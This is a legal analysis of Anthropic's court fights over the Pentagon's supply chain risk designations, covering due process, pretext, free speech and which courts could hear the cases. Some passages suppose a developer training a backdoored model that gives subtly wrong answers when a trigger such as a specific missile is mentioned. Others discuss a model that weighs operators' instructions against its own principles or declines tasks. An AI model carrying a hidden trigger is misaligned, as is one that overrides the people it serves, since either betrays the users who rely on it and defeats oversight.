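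Anthropic's private interest was its reputation and its eligibility for federal work. It estimated that the designation and related restrictions, if they stood in full, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Judge Lin called the interest significant. The D.C. Circuit had seen less at stake in April, when it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But the court was then deciding whether to suspend the designation temporarily, and it weighed the harm against military needs during an active conflict.

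The risk of a mistake weighed most heavily in Anthropic's favor. Michael had mainly feared that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic filed declarations about how its technology works. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could "readily" have corrected this misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

A hearing would have done less to settle the government's remaining fear that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model, because no company can prove in advance that it will behave honestly. But Anthropic could have described how the Pentagon tests each new version, and the Pentagon would then have had to consider whether those tests were enough.

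Nobody doubted the importance of national security, but the more relevant government interest was in acting without notice, and the Pentagon offered much less to support that. Sending Anthropic a four-page memorandum and reading its reply would have been little burden. Judge Lin contrasted the case with freezing the assets of a suspected terrorist group, where a warning gives the group time to move its money. Anthropic had no comparable way to defeat an exclusion, and the Pentagon controlled when it would deploy any future model.

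The government mainly argued that Anthropic could seek reconsideration, challenge the designation under the APA or sue for breach of contract. Judge Lin held that these later remedies were not enough without a strong justification for not holding a hearing first. The remedies are also limited. In an APA challenge, the court normally relies on the record the agency compiled, so a company that could not contribute to that record starts at a disadvantage. A contract claim might bring Anthropic money but would not restore its eligibility.

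The government argued that Anthropic should have sent the declaration about its technology to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. Judge Lin pointed out that Anthropic did not learn the basis for the designation until after it sued.

Judge Lin accepted that Anthropic knew the Pentagon objected to its contract terms, but Anthropic did not know the factual basis for calling it a supply chain risk. One could argue that the February ultimatum was still enough notice, since Hegseth told Anthropic exactly what he would do and when. But an ultimatum only lets a company avoid a penalty by giving in, without a chance to show that the penalty rests on a mistake.

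### The *Hesai* ruling

Judge Lin found in March that the lack of notice "likely violated" due process. She had stronger support by the time of her August ruling. Nine days earlier, on August 18, the D.C. Circuit had decided *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a case about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Hesai makes lidar, which uses light to measure distances and is common in driver-assistance systems. The Pentagon put the company on the list in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately imposed a new one with additional grounds and evidence. It did not first show Hesai the unclassified material or let the company respond. A district court upheld the new listing and held that any failure to give notice was harmless.

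Judge Garcia, writing for a unanimous panel, reversed. Hesai met the stigma-plus test because the listing damaged its reputation and automatically disqualified it from certain contracts, grants and loans. The Pentagon objected that Hesai had not named a specific contract it wanted. The court replied that losing the right to be considered was enough, just as the woman in *Constantineau* did not have to prove that she planned to buy a drink.

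The court decided what procedure was due by relying on two of its own decisions about groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations. In those cases it had required the government to give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written response before the designation became final. The government could postpone these steps only by showing a "particularized need." The court saw no reason to require less for the Pentagon's list.

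The Pentagon argued that the list protected national security, but the court had already rejected that general argument in the terrorism cases. The Pentagon also warned that a company with advance notice might hide its foreign ties by creating new entities or concealing its ownership. The court found that the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai in particular would do this. Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list, so it knew the Pentagon was interested in it.

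The Pentagon cited a Supreme Court decision that allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning. An owner who is warned can sail a yacht away, but no similar risk would have prevented the Pentagon from listing Hesai a few weeks later.

The court also refused to call the error harmless, even though Hesai had not identified new evidence that might have changed the result. It could not presume either way whether a response would have helped. Without seeing the evidence, Hesai could not direct its arguments at the Pentagon's reasons, and the second listing included reasons that the first did not.

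Hesai's victory was limited because the court left the 2024 listing in place when it sent the matter back for the Pentagon to provide the missing process. In any case, the Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June 2026.

The way a company pleads its claim can decide the result. Four days before *Hesai*, the same court rejected a due process claim by the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI, according to McNabb (2026) in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*. The Pentagon had also repeatedly listed DJI without advance notice (D.C. Circuit, 2026). But DJI argued only that the stigma shut it out of its trade, while Hesai relied on the loss of a specific legal right. Anthropic's claim fits Hesai's approach.

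### What *Hesai* meant for Anthropic

Judge Lin followed *Hesai* closely. She found "no principled basis" for treating a section 3252 designation differently from the listings of Chinese military companies and terrorist organizations, and noted that the government had not suggested one. The comparison is persuasive. If the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence against it before calling it a tool of the Chinese military, it should presumably have to do the same before calling an American company a potential saboteur.

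The decision should have carried even more weight in Washington, where a D.C. Circuit panel must follow earlier panels' rulings unless the full court overrules them. On August 19, the day after *Hesai*, Anthropic sent the judges in its own case a letter about a new decision. The docket entry does not name the decision, but the date strongly suggests it was *Hesai*. The government responded a week later.

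Katsas rejected the due process claim briefly, reasoning that the Pentagon had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. This distinguishes Anthropic from Hesai only if a hearing after the decision can replace one before it. *Hesai* allows that only when the government shows a particular need to delay the hearing.

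The best available ground for distinguishing *Hesai* is urgency. Section 4713 allows a delayed hearing in urgent cases, and Hegseth formally found urgency here, while the Pentagon made no similar finding in *Hesai*. But the Constitution requires a specific reason for haste, and Anthropic says Hegseth's explanation was one sentence long. The petition for rehearing argues that the result gives an American company with a history of serving the government "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations."

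| | Hesai's listing | Anthropic under section 3252 | Anthropic under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice required by the statute | None | None | Yes, with 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Main justification for acting first | National security and the risk of evasion | National security; later review was enough | An urgent national security interest |
| When the company saw the evidence | After the listing was final | After it sued | After the exclusion took effect |
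| Ruling on due process | Violation | Violation | No violation |

### The request for reconsideration

While its first petition was pending, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider the section 4713 designation. On June 4 it told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had refused. By June 18 it had filed a second petition, and the government agreed that the court should consider the two together.

The court did so and ordered another round of briefs, which ran until early August. Judge Henderson would have denied the extra briefing. The second petition appears to have challenged the refusal, which changed the dispute. The first petition concerned an exclusion imposed without a hearing. By the time the court ruled, Hegseth had received Anthropic's answer and reached the same conclusion, which let the majority treat the original lack of a hearing as harmless.

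### Can a later hearing cure the omission?

The majority's approach has practical appeal. A hearing is meant to prevent mistakes, and Hegseth already had Anthropic's objections when he refused to change his mind. Ordering him to consider them again would probably have led to the same decision.

People are less open to argument after they have committed themselves. Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" and had spent three months defending it in two courts, so admitting a mistake in June would have been much harder for him than changing course in February. A refusal in June is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard from Anthropic first.

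Anthropic's response also seems to have had some effect. According to the petition, after Anthropic explained that it could not alter a deployed model, the Pentagon said its "true concern" was that the company could modify each new version before deployment. If Anthropic had been able to reply in early March, Hegseth would have had to decide whether this narrower risk, rather than the one in the Michael memorandum, justified an immediate exclusion. He might still have decided that it did.

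*Hesai* and the terrorism cases do not quite rule out a cure. In one of those cases, an Iranian opposition group could submit evidence for its removal from the terrorist list, but the court found a violation because the group could not rebut the government's unclassified evidence before the decision became final. Anthropic was in a better position by June because it had known the contents of the Michael memorandum for more than two months. If the June refusal rested on reasons Anthropic had been able to answer, it did not have the defect the court found in the earlier cases.

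The later hearing therefore gives the Pentagon a reasonable defense of the exclusion from June onward. Its defense is much weaker for the three months before that, when Anthropic was excluded without a chance to respond. Under *Hesai*, the Pentagon needed a specific reason for delaying that chance, and one is hard to find because Hegseth was willing to keep using Claude.

Even if Anthropic had won on this point, the section 4713 designation might have stayed in effect. In *Hesai* and both terrorism cases, the D.C. Circuit left the designation in place while the government corrected its procedure. But Judge Lin canceled the section 3252 designation, partly because she had also found a substantive defect that a hearing could not fix.

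## The evidence for the finding and whether the stated reasons were genuine

A supply chain designation needs supporting evidence, and the official who makes it must act for the reasons he gives. The California court held that the section 3252 designation failed on both points, but the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the section 4713 designation. Hegseth made both decisions on the same day and relied on the Michael memorandum for both.

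### How courts review an agency's reasons

Under the APA, a court reviewing an agency's decision asks whether it was arbitrary or capricious, not whether the court would have decided the same way. Under *State Farm*, a decision fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expertise. The challenger has to prove the failing, and the court normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it decided.

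The D.C. Circuit applies the standard in 41 U.S.C. 1327(b), which repeats the APA's main grounds and adds that the court must set aside a decision that lacks "substantial support" in the record as a whole. Substantial support means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would reject it. The D.C. Circuit has long treated this as the same test of factual support that the APA's "arbitrary" standard applies, so the difference in wording does little to explain why the courts disagreed.

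The reasons also have to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said the census should ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that such a question could be reasonable but rejected the "contrived" reason for it. Officials may have political motives in addition to their stated ones. A court finds pretext only when the stated reason does not match how the agency actually decided.

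Courts give officials the most latitude on predictions about national security. Judge Lin applied the ordinary APA standard and cited the Supreme Court's warning in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." The D.C. Circuit majority stressed instead that judges should defer more when an agency is assessing national security.

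### Whether Anthropic can control a model already in use

Michael's main fear on March 2 was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the administrative record contained no explanation of how it could do so.

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from Kaplan and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business. The California court found it undisputed that the company only hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it afterward. A deployed model never changes, so new data from Anthropic cannot cause the "drift" Michael had warned about.

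Kaplan and Ramasamy work for Anthropic and had an interest in describing the technology favorably. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they could have pointed to a connection with Anthropic if one existed. The Pentagon had also described an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions," and the government never claimed that the audit had found any. The evidence supports Judge Lin, who treated the government's later retreat to the poisoning theory as a concession that the fear of live interference had been "entirely unfounded."

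### Whether it could hide a flaw in a later version

The evidence about future versions is less one-sided. Anthropic controls how it trains Claude, so it could at least try to plant a flaw. Suppose it trained a model to give slightly wrong answers only when a prompt mentioned a particular missile. Testers would probably find the flaw only if they happened to ask about that missile.

Judge Lin noted that the government offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests were good enough. This omission weakens the Pentagon's case because the Pentagon knows the limits of its own testing better than Anthropic does. The government even relied on Ramasamy's description of those tests in its brief.

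Every AI developer could plant a flaw in this way, so the finding required evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to do it. The conduct Michael cited shows disagreement and perhaps ill feeling, but no plan or past attempt to deceive the Pentagon.

Anthropic's history with the government was evidence against the finding. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration approved Claude for the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. The usage limits applied throughout that period. According to the California court, the record shows no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the Pentagon raised one in connection with the Hegseth post.

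The government later added to the record a news article that appeared to contain stronger evidence of hostility. The Information, a technology news site, published what it described as an internal memorandum that Amodei sent his employees on February 27. In it he called much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon "just straight up lies." An official could reasonably trust a supplier less after reading that. But the article appeared on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, and nothing suggests he had seen the memorandum earlier. Amodei reportedly wrote it hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, so some of the hostility was a reaction to that decision.

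### The Michael declarations of March 17 and 24

Michael gave the California court two sworn declarations while it was considering a preliminary injunction. In the first, on March 17, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off "before or during a military operation." In the second, filed a week later, the section on Anthropic's access to the model left out that prediction and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was describing the threat as "model poisoning."

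Judge Lin treated this shift as evidence that the stated reasons were not the real ones. She reasoned that if the Pentagon had believed Anthropic could shut off Claude during a battle, that danger would have been central to its case.

The government also updated statements in its brief and declaration in a letter of May 12, one week before oral argument in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The docket entry does not identify the statements, so it adds little to the evidence of pretext.

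Between the two declarations, the Pentagon abandoned its main reason and kept a secondary one. Michael's original memorandum had already warned that an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" to a new model could introduce vulnerabilities, so the change is less damaging than a wholly new reason would have been. An honest official who learns that he has misunderstood a technology should withdraw what he said about it, and a correction within one week is at least as consistent with an honest mistake as with a pretext.

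The correction still left the Pentagon with a legal problem. When an agency gives two reasons for a decision and one proves invalid, courts usually uphold the decision only if the agency would clearly have made it for the other reason alone. Nothing in the March record shows that Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic over future versions if he had known the company could not change the current one.

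His June refusal to reconsider the section 4713 designation partly solves this problem for that designation, because by then he had Anthropic's response. The California court was reviewing the March decision under the other statute, so on this point the government had a better case in Washington than in California.

### The dates of the record

Almost all the documents the Pentagon offered to support the designation came after Hegseth announced it. The only earlier document was a vendor's preliminary due diligence report dated February 26, two days after Hegseth threatened Anthropic with designation. According to the California court, the report contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon claimed.

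An official may prefer a result before the analysis is complete. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court upheld Homeland Security's decision to end a border policy even though the department had already tried to end it once. Homeland Security had spent six weeks on its second decision, and the Court considered that enough time for a genuine reconsideration. Judge Lin contrasted those six weeks with the one business day between the Hegseth post and the Michael memorandum.

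The speed of the finding alone proves little. Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic for three months, so he could describe the dispute quickly, and an agency facing a real threat should not wait six weeks. It is harder to explain why the concern appeared so late. Judge Lin found no discussion of a possible supply chain risk in the record until after the dispute had become public. Michael's emails to Amodei had dealt with contract language and acceptable uses, and in one he asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

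### The "very close" email and the Mythos model

On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" and that he was "running out of time." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security. The email was not in the administrative record, but Judge Lin considered it because courts may look beyond the record when a challenger shows signs that the agency acted in bad faith. She said she would have found pretext even without it.

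The government drew the opposite conclusion from the continuing talks, arguing that if Anthropic's speech had been the problem, the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating once the company criticized it in public. Judge Lin thought the government was quietly seeking a deal while publicly punishing the company. She considered it plausible that the Pentagon would have signed a contract once the punishment was over.

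How much the email matters depends on which danger the Pentagon feared. A contract would have done little to stop secret poisoning, and the government told the court that this risk existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." An official who feared it had no good reason to be pleased that a deal was near. But if the Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic would build its usage limits into a later model, a promise to allow all lawful uses would have helped, and Michael's optimism makes sense. The email is strong evidence against the poisoning theory and much weaker evidence against the D.C. Circuit majority's account of the risk.

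The government's later interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, raised a similar question. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model around this time. The government submitted no evidence explaining why it would work this closely with a suspected saboteur.

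Some innocent explanations are possible. By April the California injunction had suspended the President's post, so civilian agencies could work with Anthropic. The company gave national security customers its cybersecurity help for free, which may have kept some of the work outside the procurement rules. A government may also accept risks from a uniquely capable product that it would not accept from an ordinary one. Events in April are indirect evidence of what Hegseth believed on March 3.

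The reported use by the National Security Agency is the hardest to explain, because that agency is part of the Pentagon and handles some of the government's most sensitive systems. If Pentagon officials thought Anthropic might poison its models, a new model from Anthropic should have worried them more than the old one. The government may have had safeguards that made that use acceptable, but then the same safeguards might have made Claude acceptable too.

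### The First Amendment rulings

Anthropic also claimed that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. This claim affects the statutory dispute because an official who excludes a supplier to punish criticism is not acting to reduce supply chain risk. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions without that motive, a burden it does not bear under the APA.

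The California court found evidence of the motive in the government's own documents. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and treated its public statements as a reason to distrust it. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal." Judge Lin also saw little reason to announce the designation on social media before anyone had made the necessary findings, except to make an example of Anthropic.

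The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term silently. Judge Lin rejected this argument, noting that the Pentagon had accepted the usage limits for two years. She also read a government brief as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms, because the brief described a risk of secret changes that no contract could prevent.

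That reading goes too far. The brief described a risk that would remain after Anthropic signed, but it did not predict what Hegseth would have done. His ultimatum demanded a contract term and did not ask Amodei to stop talking, so accepting the term would probably have ended the matter. But this shows only that the refusal was necessary for the designation. A supplier that refused quietly might have lost its contract without being designated.

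The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic would not accept an essential contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology." The claim that succeeded in California was somewhat different, because Judge Lin had relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. The Pentagon could have resented Amodei for making the dispute public even if it did not care about his views on regulation.

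The courts were also judging different actions. Judge Lin considered the section 3252 designation together with the two posts, which contain most of the insults. She used the posts to distinguish a 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling for the government, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, where the hostile remarks appeared in talking points accompanying an executive order and the order itself contained no retaliatory language. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion. But the Michael memorandum also supports that exclusion, and its complaints about the press are hard to dismiss as stray remarks.

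### What the "ample support" finding covers

Katsas's opinion states that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued integration into its systems posed a covered risk, and cites three facts. The California ruling discusses all three but presents the second and third differently.

| Fact cited by the D.C. Circuit majority | Related findings of the California court |
|---|---|
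| Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude | Undisputed, but the two usage limits were only contract terms |
| Restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once | At the CDC, which used the commercial version, Anthropic helped fix the problem, and no evidence suggested malice |
| A dispute over an overseas military operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform | An Anthropic executive questioned the use but nobody tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection |

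The first fact is well supported because it comes from Anthropic. Katsas cites Kaplan's declaration, which the company filed to explain how safe Claude is. He also quotes Amodei on training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality." A judge worried about reliability can read those words as a sign that the model may weigh a soldier's instruction against its own principles.

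The third fact is the weakest. Michael's memorandum described the use of Claude in the operation as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, which is hard to reconcile with uncertainty about whether those terms barred it. The Pentagon could answer that if Anthropic questioned even a permitted use, it might cause more trouble over a doubtful one. Amodei's assurance weakens that answer, but an official did not have to find the assurance fully convincing.

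Together, the three facts support the modest conclusion that a future version of Claude might decline something the military wants. Judge Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a system and found none. The courts read their statutes to require different risks, so both could be right about whether the evidence was sufficient.

Katsas and Judge Lin cannot both be fully right about why Hegseth acted. Katsas attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, while Judge Lin attributed the designation mainly to Anthropic's public criticism. Hegseth could have had both motives, since Anthropic refused the term and publicly defended its refusal at almost the same time. But neither explanation depends on a fear that Anthropic would shut off Claude during a battle, which was the main danger described in the memorandum Hegseth relied on.

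Judge Lin's finding of pretext is persuasive as applied to that original fear and to the poisoning theory that replaced it. The ultimatum, the email and the work on Mythos fit poorly with a belief that Anthropic might commit sabotage. They fit better with a genuine worry that it would keep restricting its product, which the D.C. Circuit majority considered sufficient.

### The case for leaving distrust to the Pentagon

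The government's best argument is that a military has to decide whom to trust before it has proof. A supplier that means to betray it will hide the evidence, so waiting for proof may mean waiting until a system fails in combat. Wrongly trusting a supplier could get soldiers killed, while wrongly excluding one mostly costs money. Judges review a paper record months later and would not have to rely on the product themselves.

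Supreme Court precedent gives this argument some support. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Court held that a personnel board could not review the merits of the denial, because officials with the right expertise should predict whether someone will be reliable. The Navy did not have to show that he had done anything disloyal as an employee. The Pentagon can argue that it should have similar freedom to decide whether to trust a company whose software helps direct military operations.

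Hostile remarks do not always defeat a security rationale either. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the President's earlier statements about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security purpose.

D.C. Circuit judges showed sympathy for this view throughout the case. When they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation in April, they warned against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a conflict, as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the May argument, Judge Rao seemed receptive to the idea that courts should not second-guess findings of security risk, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The September opinion likewise treated weighing a new technology's risks as the Secretary's responsibility.

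The precedents have limits. *Egan* concerned access to military secrets, and no statute gave the board power to review the reasons for denying access. Congress expressly told the D.C. Circuit to check whether a section 4713 exclusion has substantial support, which would be pointless if an official's distrust were always enough. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, several agencies had reviewed other countries' vetting practices for months before the President acted, while Michael had one business day.

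Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may stop buying from a supplier it distrusts. The argument for deference fully justifies that choice, but it is less convincing for a formal finding that carries a public stigma and binds other companies. Judge Lin worried that officials could use unexplained distrust against any critic. At the July hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer.

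A court can also test an official's sincerity without deciding whom the military should trust. It can ask whether the facts he cited were true, whether he had them when he decided, and whether his colleagues acted as if they believed him. Most of Judge Lin's analysis consisted of such questions, which do not require military expertise.

### Where the dissent leaves the question

Bloomberg Government reported that, at the May argument, Judge Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic. She also said the Pentagon had failed to support its claims.

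Her written dissent addressed only the definition of supply chain risk, as CCIA notes, and left open whether the Pentagon's reasons were genuine. If the full court adopts her reading, it could rule for Anthropic without examining Hegseth's motives. If it keeps the majority's reading, Anthropic would have to persuade it that the Pentagon did not really act on the broader risk the majority accepted. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence against the sabotage theory.

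## Which courts may review the designation, and what is in force

Anthropic sued twice because challenges under the two statutes must be heard in different courts. Neither court has to follow the other's reasoning, so the section 4713 designation remains in force while a California judgment blocks the other measures against the company.

### Two statutes, two routes

Under FASCSA, suppliers must challenge section 4713 exclusions directly in the D.C. Circuit. They have 60 days to file a petition after receiving notice of a covered procurement action (41 U.S.C. 1327). The same law bars other judicial review of any "action taken under" section 4713, as Katsas notes in his opinion, so Judge Lin could not have heard that challenge. Anthropic received its letter on March 4 and filed its petition five days later.

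Section 3252 does not name a court, so a company challenging a designation under it has to use the ordinary route for complaints about federal agencies, an APA suit in a federal district court. Companies can usually bring such suits where they are based, and Anthropic is based in San Francisco. It could not have added this claim to its D.C. Circuit petition, because appeals courts review agency decisions directly only when a statute provides for it. Its claims about the two social media posts also had to start in a district court.

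This arrangement allowed two courts to disagree about the same officials and the same memorandum. The D.C. Circuit is also the only appeals court that can hear a direct challenge to an exclusion under section 4713, so the panel's reading applies in practice to every federal agency and supplier unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

### The clause that limits review

Section 3252 contains a clause that might have kept Anthropic out of court altogether. The Secretary may withhold the reasons for an exclusion if he finds in writing that disclosing them would be riskier for national security than keeping them secret. Once he has used that power, the clause rules out review of anything he does "under such authority," both "in a bid protest" at the Government Accountability Office "or in any Federal court." (A bid protest is a supplier's formal complaint about how an agency awarded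 a contract.)

On a broad reading, "such authority" means everything section 3252 allows, so withholding the reasons also protects the exclusion from review. One practical argument for this reading is that a lawsuit over the exclusion could expose the secrets the Secretary is trying to protect. But this reading would also let him escape review of a weak decision by classifying his reasons.

On a narrow reading, "such authority" means only the power just mentioned in the clause, the power to withhold information. A supplier could not sue to force the Pentagon to disclose its reasons but could still challenge the exclusion. The clause may be narrower still if "in a bid protest" applies to the courts as well as to the Government Accountability Office. It would then not cover an ordinary APA suit like Anthropic's.

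The narrow reading fits the grammar better, as well as the usual presumption that Congress wants courts to be able to review agency actions. When Congress wanted to keep cases out of the district courts in FASCSA, it said so plainly and provided another court instead. Even the broad reading might not block constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a fired CIA employee could not bring an APA claim but could still argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly ruled that out.

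The California case did not depend on which reading is right. The clause applies only if the Secretary has limited disclosure, and the two findings in Hegseth's letter, as quoted in the August ruling, concern necessity and less intrusive measures, not disclosure. The government also filed its whole record publicly, which would have made a claim of secrecy hard to maintain. The clause could not have protected the ban on commercial activity in Hegseth's post either, because the government conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

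### The D.C. Circuit's April order

On March 11, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation until the court ruled on it. A court considering such a request asks whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later victory cannot repair, and how a suspension would affect the other side and the public. On April 8, the panel denied the request on the balance of harms and declined to assess who was likely to win.

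The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. But they considered the harm mainly financial. They thought a hearing mattered to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and that the company had not shown that the designation was deterring its speech during the case.

They also doubted how large the losses would be. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He had also told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had reached second place in the app store. Anthropic had nevertheless documented potentially significant losses, particularly if other agencies also dropped Claude.

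The panel weighed this against the military's needs during an ongoing conflict. It wrote that a suspension would force the Pentagon to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services." The judges noted that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for updates to Claude, that the two had recently disagreed about permitted military uses, and that their relationship had badly deteriorated.

This overstates what a suspension would have required. The Pentagon could still have ended its own contracts with Anthropic and stopped using Claude, as Judge Lin's March injunction expressly allowed. A suspension would mainly have removed the legal basis for keeping Claude out of other companies' Pentagon work, so the Pentagon would have had to exclude it contract by contract. That would have been a real burden during a conflict, but a smaller one than having to keep an unwanted supplier.

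The government had also suggested that section 1327 gives the D.C. Circuit no power to suspend an exclusion. The panel did not need to decide this. If the government is right, a supplier excluded under section 4713 cannot get temporary relief from any court.

### Whether there was anything to review yet

The panel agreed to hear the case quickly and told the parties to address three questions:

1. Did the court have jurisdiction under section 1327, which provides for review of "covered procurement actions"?
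2. Had the government directed or taken any specific covered procurement action against Anthropic?
3. Could Anthropic affect how its models worked before or after delivering them, and if so, how?

The third question concerned the evidence of risk. The first two arose because section 4713 separates a determination from the actions it permits. Suppose the Secretary signs a determination in March, but no official excludes the supplier from a contract until June. If only the June decision is a covered procurement action, a petition filed in March is too early. The supplier could not go to a district court in the meantime either, because section 1327 bars it from doing so.

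Anthropic had a good argument that the Pentagon had already acted. The April order recorded that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Excluding a subcontractor is one of the covered procurement actions the statute lists. According to Anthropic's petition, the Pentagon also announced in its notice that it would take all of those actions, including directing Anthropic's exclusion from current and future supply chains, though that wording could describe a plan.

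In September the majority decided the question in favor of review. It denied both petitions on their merits, and a federal court without jurisdiction would have had to dismiss them instead. Katsas also described the case as arising from a decision "to exclude Claude," treating the exclusion as something the Pentagon had already done.

The result helps suppliers that want to sue early. But if a broad notice like Anthropic's counts as notice of a covered procurement action, the 60 days probably start when it arrives, and a supplier that waits until it loses a particular contract could miss the deadline.

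### Why the California court canceled the designation

Courts usually cancel an unlawful agency decision, a remedy called vacatur. The government instead asked Judge Lin to send the section 3252 designation and the Hegseth post back to the Pentagon and leave both in effect in the meantime.

Courts in the Ninth Circuit choose between these remedies by weighing how serious the errors are and how much disruption canceling the decision would cause. In a 2012 environmental case that Judge Lin cited, the appeals court left a decision in place because canceling it would have been "economically disastrous" and might have led to regional blackouts. She found nothing comparable here. The errors involved the substantive requirements of section 3252 as well as its procedures, and the Pentagon could not fix the commercial ban by giving better reasons, because Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

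She added that the government had not shown any harm, even though her preliminary injunction had already blocked the section 3252 designation for five months. The section 4713 designation was in force throughout that period and excluded Anthropic from a wider range of Pentagon work, so that period does not show how the Pentagon would have managed with no designation at all. The wider exclusion also made it unlikely that canceling the section 3252 designation would cause much disruption.

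Judge Lin also granted a permanent injunction. The government objected that she could not order both vacatur and an injunction for the same harm, citing a Supreme Court statement that an injunction is unnecessary when vacatur is enough. She answered that vacatur would not cover Anthropic's constitutional claims about the President's post, and that without an injunction, agencies could start carrying out the post again.

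The government also argued that Anthropic did not need an injunction because it was still speaking freely, had risen in value and had not yet lost its federal contracts, although the D.C. Circuit had written in April that the Pentagon had already canceled its contracts with the company. Judge Lin attributed these circumstances to her earlier injunction. She treated the violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable harm in itself, while the D.C. Circuit's April order had focused mainly on financial harm.

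The injunction binds the Federal Housing Finance Agency but not its work as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because Anthropic did not answer the government's argument on that point. The five agencies that defeated the section 558 claim, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, lost on the free speech and due process claims. Only the defendants against which Anthropic had no evidence won on every claim. Judge Lin delayed her March injunction for seven days but refused to do the same for this one.

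### The pending appeals

In its October 13 filing, Anthropic asks either the original panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the full court should do so because the case raises "questions of exceptional importance," as Bot Mutiny reports, and because the panel's decision conflicts with earlier rulings. A majority of the court's active judges must vote to rehear a case en banc.

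The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it. He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. But the judges have an additional reason to take this case because it could be brought only in their court.

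No government response to the petition had become public either. This reveals little about the government's position, because federal appeals rules bar the winning side from responding unless the court asks it to. The court ordinarily asks before granting a rehearing, so a request for a response would be the first sign that it was interested in rehearing the case.

The government appealed Judge Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not seek an emergency order suspending it. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That appeal now matters little because of the August judgment, since a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one. To challenge the judgment, the government would need to file a new appeal, generally within 60 days of its entry. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary of the D.C. Circuit case,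 updated in mid-November, mentions no such appeal, but it does not follow the California docket. If the government missed the deadline, the California judgment is final.

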